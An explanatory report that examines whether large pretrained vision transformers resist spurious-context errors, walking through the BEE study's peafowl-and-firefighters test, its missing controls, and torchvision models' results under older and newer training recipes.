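# Do large pretrained vision transformers escape the spurious-context errors of older convolutional classifiers?

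## The models compared and the error they are tested for

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Some of its mistakes come from an object's surroundings. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) opens with a picture of a peafowl in full view beside firefighters, which a classifier labels "fire truck" although no truck is visible. The paper attributes the error to ImageNet, the photo collection used for the classifier's final training, in which firefighters and fire trucks often appear together. The classifier was a large vision transformer with extensive earlier training on other images, so models of that kind can make the error. Whether they make it less often than older networks is harder to settle, and if they do, there could be several reasons.

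The firefighters are an example of *spurious context*, meaning something in an image that often appears with a class in the training data but is not part of it, and that shifts a model's answer. The *induced class* is the class that the context leads the model to name even though it is absent from the image, in this case fire truck.

Context can be useful evidence. People often rely on it, as when they guess that a grey blob next to a keyboard is probably a mouse. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) treat the use of context as an error when the context alone is enough to trigger the label. Bird feeders, for example, appear in many training photographs of hummingbirds. It does little harm if a feeder makes a classifier a little more confident of "hummingbird" when the bird is also present. If the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird", the context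 has replaced the object, which Neuhaus and colleagues call a *class extension*. Context can also override an object that is present, as when some models label photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". This is called a *shared feature*, because two classes occur with the same thing but the classifier associates it with only one. Bees and hummingbirds both visit flowers, which parts of the feeder imitate. The peafowl picture is an extreme version, since people hardly ever photograph peafowl with firefighters. Early work in the field found the opposite failure, in which classifiers missed a cow on a beach because the usual grass was absent.

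### From pixels to one label

A typical ImageNet classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Many layers of arithmetic reduce these to a much shorter list of *features*, each responding to some pattern in the picture. The last layer computes a score for each of 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training sets the weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

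Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image of a peafowl alone gets a score of 9 for "peafowl" and 3 for "fire truck", and that all other classes are negligible. Softmax gives peafowl a probability of more than 99%. If firefighters are added to the image, and the features that respond to their helmets and coats add 7 to the fire truck score, fire truck has 10 and its probability rises to about 73%. The classifier can choose only one label, so it now chooses fire truck, even though the peafowl score is still 9.

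### Convolution, attention and the hybrids

A *convolutional network* computes its features with small filters, often three pixels by three, that slide across the image and apply the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a map, called a *channel*, of where its pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs.

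Beyond a certain depth, adding layers made plain networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, measured an ImageNet error of 28.5% for a plain network of 34 layers, against 27.9% for one of 18. They addressed this with the *residual network*, or ResNet, in which a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. A ResNet averages each channel over the whole image before the final layer computes the scores, so a channel that responds to helmets contributes wherever the helmets are.

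A *wide residual network* has more channels per layer instead of more layers. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reports that a wide network of 16 layers could match a thin one of about 1,000 layers on a benchmark of tiny images, with a comparable number of parameters (the adjustable weights), and trained much faster. The version relevant here is *wide_resnet50_2* from torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch software. PyTorch's documentation describes it as an ordinary 50-layer ResNet with twice as many channels in the inner layer of every block (1,024 instead of 512 in the last block).

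The *vision transformer*, or ViT, does not use sliding filters. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treated them as a language model treats words. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and puts one extra vector, the *class token*, at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through layers of *attention*. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so they differ between images. After the last layer, it computes the class scores from the class token alone. In the name ViT-L/16, L stands for "Large" (24 layers, about 300 million parameters) and 16 is the patch size.

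Attention lets distant parts of a picture affect one another from the first layer on, and researchers have drawn opposite but plausible expectations from this. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, report a common conjecture that global attention yields more robust features. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, began from the worry that a network with global attention and fewer built-in assumptions about images might pick up accidental associations more readily.

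Two further designs fall between convolutional networks and transformers. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer that restricts attention to windows of seven by seven patches. It shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and it merges neighbouring patches stage by stage, much as a convolutional network shrinks its feature maps. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet-50 changed step by step towards Swin's layout, with changes such as larger filters and fewer activation functions, but without attention. If attention itself protects against spurious context, ConvNeXt should lack that protection.

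### What the networks are trained on

*ImageNet-1k* is the standard set, with about 1.3 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) counts 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes in its parent collection, *ImageNet-21k*, and 12,358,688 images in 11,221 classes after removing rare classes. Web-scale collections are larger still. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) used about 3.6 billion Instagram photographs to train networks to predict the hashtags users had attached. Such labels require no separate annotation, but they are noisy because some hashtags, such as "#repost", don't describe the picture as "#cat" usually does.

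Vision transformers are especially sensitive to the size of their training set. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet-1k alone, without strong regularisation, accuracy was a few points below that of comparable ResNets. With 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or surpassed the ResNets.

*Pre-training* is training a model on a first, usually larger, dataset before adapting it to the task at hand. *Fine-tuning* adapts the model by continuing to train all its weights on the task's own data, while a *linear probe* freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only a single linear layer on their outputs. PyTorch's *vit_l_16* documentation lists three versions, or *weight sets*, of the ViT-L/16 architecture. Trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 reaches 79.7% accuracy. It reaches 85.1% with Instagram pre-training and a linear probe, and 88.1% with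 the same pre-training and full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version also takes much larger images, 512 pixels a side, so its three-point gain over the linear probe is not due to fine-tuning alone.

In torchvision, "pre-trained" describes all ready-made weights, including those trained only on ImageNet-1k. The default ViT-L/16 weights are among these, so a "large pretrained vision transformer" from torchvision may have had no pre-training in the sense used above.

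### How the error gets in, and why accuracy does not show it

ImageNet-1k has a class for fire trucks but none for firefighters. Photographs containing firefighters tend to be labeled "fire truck", so a model can reduce its training error by associating helmets and coats with that label. Pictures that would weaken this association, such as firefighters beside a peafowl or on their own, are rare or missing. Nothing in the training procedure distinguishes parts of the truck from things that often appear with it.

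Objects appear in similar contexts in the training and validation images, so a model that uses firefighters as evidence for fire trucks will mostly be right on the validation images and may even score higher for it. Păduraru and colleagues' main criticism of methods that look for spurious context among a model's validation errors is that they need counterexamples, which seldom exist outside purpose-built benchmarks. Even if one of the 50,000 validation images showed a peafowl with firefighters, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points. Exposing the error therefore requires images made or selected for the purpose. One suitable method is a *context-insertion test*, which keeps the object in view, adds to or replaces its surroundings, and measures how the model's answers change.

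### Four explanations for a difference between models

If a vision transformer does better than a ResNet on such a test, attention may not be the reason, because the two usually differ in other ways too. A selection from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* shows some of these differences.

| Weight set | Design | Parameters (millions) | Training data | ImageNet-1k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
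| AlexNet | convolutional | 61.1 | ImageNet-1k | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, older recipe | residual | 25.6 | ImageNet-1k | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | residual | 25.6 | ImageNet-1k | 80.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, older recipe | wide residual | 68.9 | ImageNet-1k | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, newer recipe | wide residual | 68.9 | ImageNet-1k | 81.6% |
| ViT-L/16, from scratch | transformer | 304.3 | ImageNet-1k | 79.7% |
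| ViT-L/16, linear probe | transformer | 304.3 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.1% |
| Swin-B | hybrid transformer | 87.8 | ImageNet-1k | 83.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | modernised convolutional | 88.6 | ImageNet-1k | 84.1% |

*Architecture* is the first candidate. To isolate it, one would hold the data and the training procedure fixed and change only the layers.

The *training recipe* covers the other training settings: the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, the regularisation, and the augmentation (cropping, blending or partly erasing training images). It can have a large effect on accuracy. *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, first retrained the plain ResNet-50 with a transformer-style recipe, using 300 passes instead of 90 and much heavier augmentation. This raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% before any change to the architecture, about half of the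 total gain to 81.4%, where the convolutional network overtook the small Swin. Some of this augmentation could affect how a network uses context. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and splits the label between the two, so the network trains on objects in unusual surroundings. The name "ResNet-50" alone does not identify the model, because torchvision's old command for loading a trained ResNet-50 fetches the 76.1% version and its new default fetches the 80.9% version.

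Pinto and colleagues object to giving both families the same training recipe. They cite an earlier comparison that cut a transformer's training from 300 passes over the data to 100 and removed augmentation to match a ResNet-50, which left the transformer far below its usual accuracy. They instead let each family keep the recipe that suits it. This comparison can guide a practitioner's choice of model, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe.

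The models also differ in *pre-training data*. A larger dataset may include firefighters without trucks, but it can also contain many more images of the two together, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k brings the original pairing back. Pinto and colleagues criticise a study that concluded in favour of transformers after comparing transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k.

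The simplest possible explanation is general accuracy. A better classifier may give the peafowl a higher score, which is harder for another class to exceed, regardless of how the network responds to firefighters. If accuracy were the only factor, equally accurate models should suffer equally from spurious context, whatever their design. The table includes some useful pairs for checking this. For example, the newer ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than the ViT-L/16 trained from scratch, with about a twelfth of the parameters.

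### Measuring the drop

The effect of misleading context is usually measured by the *drop*, which is accuracy in a comparison condition minus accuracy with that context, in percentage points. Depending on the test, the comparison condition may show the object by itself or in its usual surroundings, and drops measured against different conditions are not interchangeable.

Suppose a test has 100 pictures of a beagle alone and 100 of a beagle beside a piano stool. Model A gets 95 of the first set right and 75 of the second, Model B gets 70 and 50, and Model C gets 25 and 15. C has the smallest drop, 10 points against 20 for the others, but it is the least accurate on both sets and loses the largest share of its correct answers, 40% against 29% for B and 21% for A. So a drop means little without the accuracy on the pictures of the beagle alone. Low accuracy there also points to some other problem,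 such as a model that confuses similar breeds or pictures in which the dog is hard to make out.

The drop in accuracy also doesn't show which wrong labels replaced the correct ones. If most of model A's 25 errors in the second set are "grand piano", the stool has acted as spurious context. If the errors are spread across other breeds of hound, the stool may only have hidden part of the dog.

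## Firefighters beside a peafowl: how one test was built

The peafowl picture came from a search for spurious context that starts from a classifier's weights instead of its mistakes. Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues first described the search in *ConceptDrift* (2024), and they call it BEE in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. For each ImageNet class, the search ranks phrases, such as "firefighters", that might push the classifier towards that class. The team then had an image generator draw some of these things next to an unrelated animal, and counted how often the classifier still named the animal.

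### Reading cues from the weights

The classifier consists of a linear probe and a frozen model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which contains a large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and a matching description get similar vectors, called *embeddings*. All the embeddings here have length 1, so the dot product of two of them (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how similar they are, with a maximum of 1.

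The probe has one weight vector per class. A picture's score for a class is the dot product of that vector with the picture's embedding, times a constant. Păduraru and colleagues start each vector at CLIP's embedding of the class name, rather than at the usual random weights. So the probe works as a classifier even before training, and gives each picture the class name that fits it best. Training on ImageNet-1k then moves the vectors away from the names, towards whatever helps to tell the training photographs apart.

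The arithmetic of training explains why firefighters would pull on the fire truck vector. For every fire truck photograph, training adds a little of the photograph's embedding to that vector, in proportion to how far the predicted probability of "fire truck" falls short of 1. For every other photograph, training subtracts a little of its embedding, in proportion to the probability that the probe wrongly gave to "fire truck". Suppose the embedding of a typical fire truck photograph is roughly the sum of a part for the truck and a part for the crew. Training then adds both parts. Only photographs of firefighters under some other label would take the crew part away again, and ImageNet has few of those. (The optimiser rescales these steps, and the team resets every vector to length 1 after each update, but the tendency is the same.)

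The trained probe gets 82.4% of the ImageNet validation images right, so by the usual measure nothing is wrong with it.

The method needs candidate phrases to name what the vectors have picked up. A captioning model describes the training images, and a keyword extractor cuts the captions into short phrases. A filter then deletes any word that occurs in a class name or is a broader or narrower term for a class, using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. This removes "truck" and "vehicle" but keeps "firefighters". On smaller datasets the filter also used a language model. On ImageNet it used WordNet alone, which left 368,170 phrases.

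BEE scores each phrase *c* against each class *k*:

score(*k*, *c*) = *w*ₖ · *M*(*c*) − min over all classes *j* of *w*ⱼ · *M*(*c*)

Here *w*ₖ is the trained weight vector of class *k*, and *M*(*c*) is CLIP's embedding of the phrase. The first term measures how well the phrase fits the class. The second term measures how well it fits the class it fits least, and subtracting this penalises phrases that fit every class. With invented numbers, "close up" might have a similarity of 0.20 to the fire truck vector and 0.18 to the vector of the class it fits least, for a score of 0.02. "Firefighters" might have 0.25 and −0.08, for a score of 0.33.

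The top of the actual list for "fire truck" looks like this:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| firefighter spraying | 0.342 |
| group of firefighters | 0.335 |
| firefighters | 0.331 |
| firefighter | 0.315 |
| firefighter wearing | 0.284 |
| hydrant spraying | 0.268 |
| firefighter wearing a | 0.266 |
| firefighter cuts | 0.261 |
| farmall parked | 0.259 |
| dashboard with flames | 0.258 |
| flames painted | 0.254 |

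Firefighters dominate the list, appearing in several phrase fragments left by the keyword extractor. The phrase with "Farmall", a make of tractor, probably got through because WordNet has no entry for the brand. BEE decides how far down a list to go by sorting and smoothing the scores, drawing a straight line from the first to the last, and cutting where the curve falls furthest below the line.

A high score does not show that a cue points to one class only. The formula in the paper uses the lowest similarity among the other classes, so a phrase can score high for several related classes at once. In the published lists, for example, "markers" scores 0.361 for "ballpoint pen" and 0.339 for "eraser". bit-ml, the research group behind the paper, gives a different formula in its online summary, with the *highest* similarity in place of the lowest. The published lists cannot come from that version,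 because it would allow a phrase to have a positive score for one class at most.

The lists also mix things that accompany an object with things that resemble it. WordNet filtering removes broader and narrower terms but keeps neighbouring ones, so the list for "bald eagle" starts with "osprey flying", and kettles fill the top of the list for "coffeemaker". A classifier that confuses an osprey with an eagle is confusing similar objects, which is a different problem from being misled by context, as when it confuses firefighters with their truck.

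The formula uses the trained vectors themselves, not the distance they moved during training, so the score includes any association that was there at the start. CLIP may well have placed the words "firefighter" and "fire truck" near each other before the ImageNet training, since people often mention them together. Păduraru and colleagues attribute the error to ImageNet, which is plausible given how training works, but the ranking alone cannot separate ImageNet's contribution from that of CLIP's earlier training. Computing the same scores for the untrained probe and testing it on the same pictures would help.

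### Six prompts, 6,000 pictures

Once the probe is trained, BEE ranks phrases using no images, by comparing the phrases' embeddings with the probe's weight vectors. The team therefore needed pictures to test whether firefighters in an image have the same effect as the word. ImageNet's validation images were of little use, for the reasons given earlier, so the team generated new ones with FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

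The team wrote a pair of prompts for each of three scenarios and generated 1,000 pictures per prompt. One prompt in each pair mentioned only an animal, as in "a photo of a peafowl", and the other added the suspected cue, as in "firemen and a peafowl". The generator sometimes added a fire truck that wasn't in the prompt, or drew the wrong breed of dog or species of bird. The team therefore inspected the pictures by hand, which is why they say they tested only a handful of the cues that BEE had found.

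The first scenario is the peafowl with firefighters. In the second, a man in a chair reads a newspaper with a Mexican hairless dog in his lap, because "reading a newspaper" comes first on the list for "crossword". The third puts a Bernese mountain dog near shrimp and pasta, which rank high on the list for "American lobster". The table shows the CLIP probe's predictions as percentages of the pictures.

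| Animal and added context | Correct, animal alone | Correct, with context | Induced class, with context | Any other answer, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firefighters | 100.0 | 5.3 | 93.4 (fire truck) | 1.3 |
| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | 36.6 (crossword) | 62.5 |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | 37.2 (American lobster) | 52.2 |

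The drops are 94.7, 46.6 and 89.2 points when compared with the animal alone. The probe never predicted the induced class when the animal appeared alone.

Nearly every error in the peafowl test is the one the list predicted, and the probe makes it with high confidence. Păduraru and colleagues report an average probability of 78.9% for "fire truck" over all the pictures with firefighters. Since "fire truck" won in 93.4% of them, its average probability where it won must have been above 80%.

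The results for the dog scenarios are less clear. In the lobster case, "American lobster" had an average probability of 14.8% over all the pictures and was the top prediction in 37.2% of them. By the same calculation, its probability in the pictures where it ranked first was at most 40% on average. The probe's confidence was low on these pictures, and "American lobster" was often just the highest of many low-probability labels.

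In the newspaper case, the probe classified only 47.5% of the pictures correctly before the newspaper was added. FLUX may draw Mexican hairless dogs badly, or the probe may not recognise them well. Adding the newspaper lowered accuracy by 46.6 points, which eliminated almost all of the correct answers.

### Does the result depend on the generator?

FLUX, the image generator, might draw peafowl strangely whenever firefighters are present, or add hints of a truck to the background that a human inspector would miss. The probe's errors would then be evidence about FLUX as much as about CLIP.

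To check this, Păduraru and colleagues made forty pictures with ChatGPT-4o. Twenty showed a peafowl alone, and twenty showed a peafowl with a firefighter but no truck. The probe classified all the peafowl-only pictures correctly, but only ten of those with a firefighter. It labeled the other ten "fire truck".

The paper presents this as confirmation that the result does not depend on FLUX. That seems right about the existence of the effect, since pictures from a generator with different tendencies led to the same specific mistake. But the size of the effect varied. Ten correct out of twenty is compatible with a true accuracy of about 30% to 70%, and even 30% is far above the 5.3% on the FLUX pictures. Something about the pictures made a large difference, perhaps the number of firefighters (the FLUX prompt asked for "firemen", while the smaller set had one firefighter per picture) or how much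 of the frame the bird took up. The 94.7-point drop therefore applies to one prompt and one generator, not to putting firefighters next to a bird in general.

The team also searched Google News for real photographs of the same combination, and reported that these confirmed the ChatGPT-4o figures. They do not say how many photographs they used, but the number was probably small, because such pictures are rare and someone has to find, license and label each one by hand. Even a few are useful, because they show that the error also happens outside generated images.

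### The missing plumber

The images from the two peafowl prompts differ in more than the firefighters. "A photo of a peafowl" most likely gives a portrait, with the bird large and central. When firefighters are added, the bird may be smaller, partly hidden or off to one side, and it may be on a street instead of a lawn. The picture also now contains people. Any of these changes could lower accuracy even if the classifier had not linked firefighters to fire trucks.

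The usual remedy is a neutral companion. If the team had also generated "plumbers and a peafowl", the drop would split into two parts:

(accuracy alone − accuracy with plumbers) + (accuracy with plumbers − accuracy with firefighters)

The first part is the effect of having anything else in the picture, and only the second part is due to firefighters in particular. If the probe got 90% of the plumber pictures right, for example, 10 of the 94.7 points would be due to the busier picture and the other 84.7 to the firefighters. None of the three scenarios includes a condition like the plumber pictures.

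The missing control probably matters little for the peafowl and the CLIP probe. A smaller or partly hidden bird might be labeled "hen" or "ostrich", but there is no obvious reason it would be labeled "fire truck" in 93.4% of pictures, so the induced class largely substitutes for a control. The omission is more serious when the same pictures are used to compare networks. A network that is bad at small birds in crowded scenes would lose accuracy beside plumbers too, but its drop would be mistaken for sensitivity to firefighters.

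The dog scenarios need the control much more. With shrimp and pasta in the picture, 52.2% of the answers are neither the dog nor the lobster. Păduraru and colleagues report only the correct and the induced class, so we don't know what those answers were, but some may be reasonable. ImageNet-1k has classes for "plate" and "carbonara", and a picture of pasta near a dog can clearly show a plate and something very like carbonara. The scoring counts both answers as errors because the prompt was about a dog. In such a case, the picture has two or more nameable things in it and the classifier can give only one label, which is a different problem from the misleading context in the firefighter example, where the named object is missing.

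Even the lobster answers are not clear evidence of a context error. Shrimp, like lobsters, are crustaceans with segmented tails and long antennae, and they turn pink when cooked, so a probe that labels a plate of shrimp "American lobster" may be confusing two similar animals. The list for the class also contains "mussels" and "seafood", which look nothing like a lobster but are often served with it, so context probably plays some part, though the pictures can't show how much. Replacing the shrimp with mussels would have tested context better, and pasta with meatballs would have made a decent neutral control.

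The newspaper scenario has a similar weakness, since newspapers print crosswords. If a generated newspaper page shows something like a grid, "crossword" is a poor description of the whole picture but hardly a hallucination. The second prompt also adds a man, a chair and a newspaper all at once, and moves the dog into a lap.

More recent work on a related problem shows what a matched control looks like in practice. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They wanted to know how far each model relies on a cue, and defined reliance as a difference between two error rates:

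reliance = error after a misleading edit − error after a matched control edit

The scene-context test used photographs of everyday scenes, digitally edited to erase every instance of some object but keep the things that usually accompany it. The model was then asked whether the object was there. The control used the same edited photograph but asked about a different absent object, unrelated to the scene. Both cases include smudges from the erasing and any general habit of answering yes, so subtracting the control result from the test result removes most of both effects. In a further check on two models, placebo edits shifted the answers by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

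A controlled measure of this kind can help predict errors on ordinary pictures. Across 18 models, reliance measured on edited photographs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the models reported absent objects in unedited ones (1 would mean the same order). The correlation for the models' general tendency to answer yes was 0.53. On a different collection of web images, the tendency to answer yes was the better predictor, at 0.70 compared with 0.59 for reliance, so subtracting a control does not always improve prediction.

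Mohammad and Younis used yes-or-no questions and didn't test ImageNet classifiers, so their numbers don't apply directly to the peafowl. But their subtraction would be easy to copy. One could use an editing tool to turn the firefighters in the existing pictures into plumbers, leaving the bird and the background untouched, and then subtract the error rate on the edited pictures from the error rate on the originals. That would control for the bird's size, its position and the presence of people.

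### A test chosen with one model's help

BEE found its cues in the weights of one classifier, then used those cues to test the same classifier. In this report, a *selection model* is a model that helps choose a test's cues or images. A test built this way can be unusually hard for its selection model and for closely related models.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models are each misled by ten of a hundred possible cues, and four of those cues mislead both. The models are equally easy to mislead. But on a test built from the first model's ten cues, the first model fails all ten and the second fails four. Anyone who looked only at this test would conclude that the second model is much more robust, and a test built from the second model's ten cues would lead to the opposite conclusion.

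BEE's cues were heavily selected. The method ranked 368,170 phrases for each class and kept the top of the list, and the researchers then picked three cues to try and the animals to put beside them. They don't seem to have also selected individual pictures for their power to mislead, since they kept pictures that the probe got right, as the 5.3% shows. Even so, the three drops are examples of how badly spurious context can mislead the CLIP probe, not estimates of how often it does so or how badly a typical cue does.

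The same point limits comparisons with other networks. CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with very large-scale pre-training, might be expected to do well here, but it failed on about 95% of the peafowl pictures with firefighters. If an old convolutional network did better on them, this would not prove that old convolutional networks are more robust, because nobody searched for the old network's own weak points. The fair comparisons are between networks that were not used to choose the test, though some of these might share more of CLIP's weaknesses than others, for example because they have a similar architecture or were trained on similar web images.

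Păduraru and colleagues argue that the cues are not a quirk of the CLIP probe, because networks trained independently of it also lose accuracy on these pictures. They tested many ready-made ImageNet models from torchvision, and nearly all did worse with firefighters in the picture. This is good evidence that the cue exists. A link between firefighters and fire trucks that appears in dozens of separately trained networks most likely comes from something they share, and the ImageNet photographs are the obvious candidate. But the result does not make the probe's 94.7-point drop comparable with the other models' drops.

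In the abstract of the conference version, Păduraru and colleagues also claim that the cues "persist after full fine-tuning". *ConceptDrift* calls its CLIP model "fine-tuned on ImageNet", but the training procedure it gives is that of a linear probe on frozen embeddings, so this model doesn't support the claim. The support comes from other networks. Most of the torchvision models learned ImageNet with all their weights free to change, and a few of these are vision transformers that were pre-trained on Instagram data and then fully fine-tuned. The paper also trains an ordinary ResNet-50 on bird photographs and finds that the cues from BEE are useful for making it more robust there.

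So a cue found with a linear probe can mislead a fully trained network. The paper reports no test of whether it would still mislead CLIP ViT-L/14 itself after full fine-tuning, which would change CLIP's features as well. Those changes could sharpen the difference between a truck and its crew, or blur it because training on ImageNet-1k never rewards a network for telling the two apart.

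## The same pictures shown to torchvision's ImageNet models

Păduraru and colleagues also ran 113 of torchvision's ImageNet weight sets on the generated pictures, covering every set with a listed ImageNet accuracy except DenseNet-169. They used the peafowl with firefighters and the Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta, but left out the newspaper scenario. Each network classified 1,000 pictures per prompt. The researchers had used the CLIP probe, but none of these networks, to help choose the cues.

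All 113 models lost accuracy when firefighters appeared with the peafowl, by between 0.3 and 95.4 percentage points. On the peafowl alone, 112 models got every picture right, so their drop is 100 minus their accuracy with firefighters. The other, a very small network, got 99.8%. The same subtraction doesn't work for the dog scenario, because accuracy on the dog alone ranges from 36.9% to 100%.

The table gives the best-known networks and every ViT and wide ResNet in the comparison. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

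| Network | Training | ImageNet-1k | Peafowl with firefighters | Dog alone | Dog with shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet-1k | 56.5 | 4.6 | 96.2 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, older recipe | 76.1 | 30.1 | 73.9 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, newer recipe | 80.9 | 80.1 | 99.7 | 88.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet-1k, older recipe | 78.5 | 60.6 | 95.7 | 63.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet-1k, newer recipe | 81.6 | 83.9 | 99.5 | 85.4 |
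| Wide ResNet-101-2 | ImageNet-1k, older recipe | 78.8 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 72.8 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | ImageNet-1k, newer recipe | 82.5 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 84.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | ImageNet-1k | 84.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet-1k | 84.4 | 88.2 | 99.6 | 81.9 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-1k | 83.6 | 81.5 | 95.2 | 72.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-1k | 75.9 | 56.1 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 81.1 | 85.4 | 97.1 | 75.2 |
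| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet-1k | 77.0 | 54.0 | 96.9 | 82.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 79.7 | 55.9 | 95.3 | 76.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Instagram, linear probe | 81.9 | 79.2 | 99.9 | 84.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Instagram, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 88.9 | 95.8 | 59.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | Instagram, linear probe | 85.1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | Instagram, fine-tuned | 88.1 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | Instagram, linear probe | 85.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
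| ViT-H/14 | Instagram, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 86.4 |

In the ViT names, B, L and H stand for "Base", "Large" and "Huge". EfficientNetV2-S is a convolutional network from 2021 with 21.5 million parameters, about a fourteenth as many as ViT-L/16.

### The row behind the remark about large transformers

The paper's main text includes ten of the 113 rows and a remark that even large transformers such as ViT-L/16 are strongly affected. That remark is based on the 55.9% row. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, those weights were trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. The two ViT-L/16 versions that were pre-trained on other data score 92.1% and 97.4% on the same pictures.

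ViT-L/16 is an odd choice to represent even the transformers trained from scratch. The smaller ViT-B/16 is more accurate on ImageNet and gets 85.4% with firefighters, almost 30 points more. ViT-B/16 was trained with a modified version of the recipe from DeiT, a 2020 project on training transformers with ImageNet-1k alone, while ViT-L/16 used a modified version of torchvision's newer recipe. ViT-L/16 may also have too many parameters, at 300 million, for 1.3 million photographs. That would fit Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that transformers need more data than ResNets, but it is a guess, since each network was trained only once.

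All ten rows use the weights that torchvision labels "V1". That label means the older training recipe for the convolutional networks that have two sets of weights trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but the newer recipe for ViT-L/16. The rows therefore compare an older-recipe Wide ResNet-50-2, at 60.6%, with a newer-recipe transformer, at 55.9%. With the newer recipe, Wide ResNet-50-2 gets 83.9%, and its lead grows from 4.7 points to 28.

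Five of the ten networks have a newer set like this, and each does much better with it when firefighters are present. The main text alone makes current convolutional networks look more fragile in this test than they are.

### Same architecture, newer recipe

The full comparison includes 24 architectures trained with both an older and a newer recipe. All 24 are convolutional and were trained only on ImageNet-1k, so the models in each pair share the same architecture and training data.

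Fourteen of the 24 models belong to RegNet, a family of convolutional networks from 2020 whose designers searched for good rules for setting width and depth. The number in a name such as RegNetY-3.2GF is the computation per image in billions of operations. Unlike the X networks, the Y networks have an extra step that rescales each channel using information from the whole image.

| Architecture | ImageNet-1k, older → newer | Peafowl with firefighters | Dog alone | Dog with shrimp |
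|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 26.2 → 54.1 | 84.0 → 98.6 | 45.0 → 62.8 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.6 → 79.8 | 42.6 → 84.2 | 88.1 → 99.9 | 67.1 → 69.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 80.9 | 30.1 → 80.1 | 73.9 → 99.7 | 54.5 → 88.4 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 79.3 → 81.7 | 41.8 → 93.5 | 98.8 → 99.2 | 89.0 → 81.6 |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 78.9 → 82.0 | 33.5 → 94.6 | 99.4 → 98.4 | 90.9 → 75.4 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 80.4 → 82.9 | 86.7 → 98.7 | 97.8 → 91.8 | 49.8 → 83.5 |
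| RegNetY-32GF | 80.9 → 83.4 | 84.5 → 98.0 | 99.1 → 99.5 | 82.3 → 79.6 |

With firefighters, the newer recipe does better in all 24 pairs, by 35.4 points on average. If the recipe made no difference, the chance of this happening would be about one in 17 million. The gains are also much larger than most gaps between architectures. With its architecture unchanged, RegNetY-3.2GF goes from about the level of an old ResNet-50 to well above every ViT trained from scratch.

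Better general accuracy doesn't explain this. MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, gains only 0.3 points on ImageNet from the newer recipe, but its accuracy on the pictures with firefighters doubles. EfficientNet-B1 gains 1.2 points on ImageNet and 41.6 points on the pictures with firefighters.

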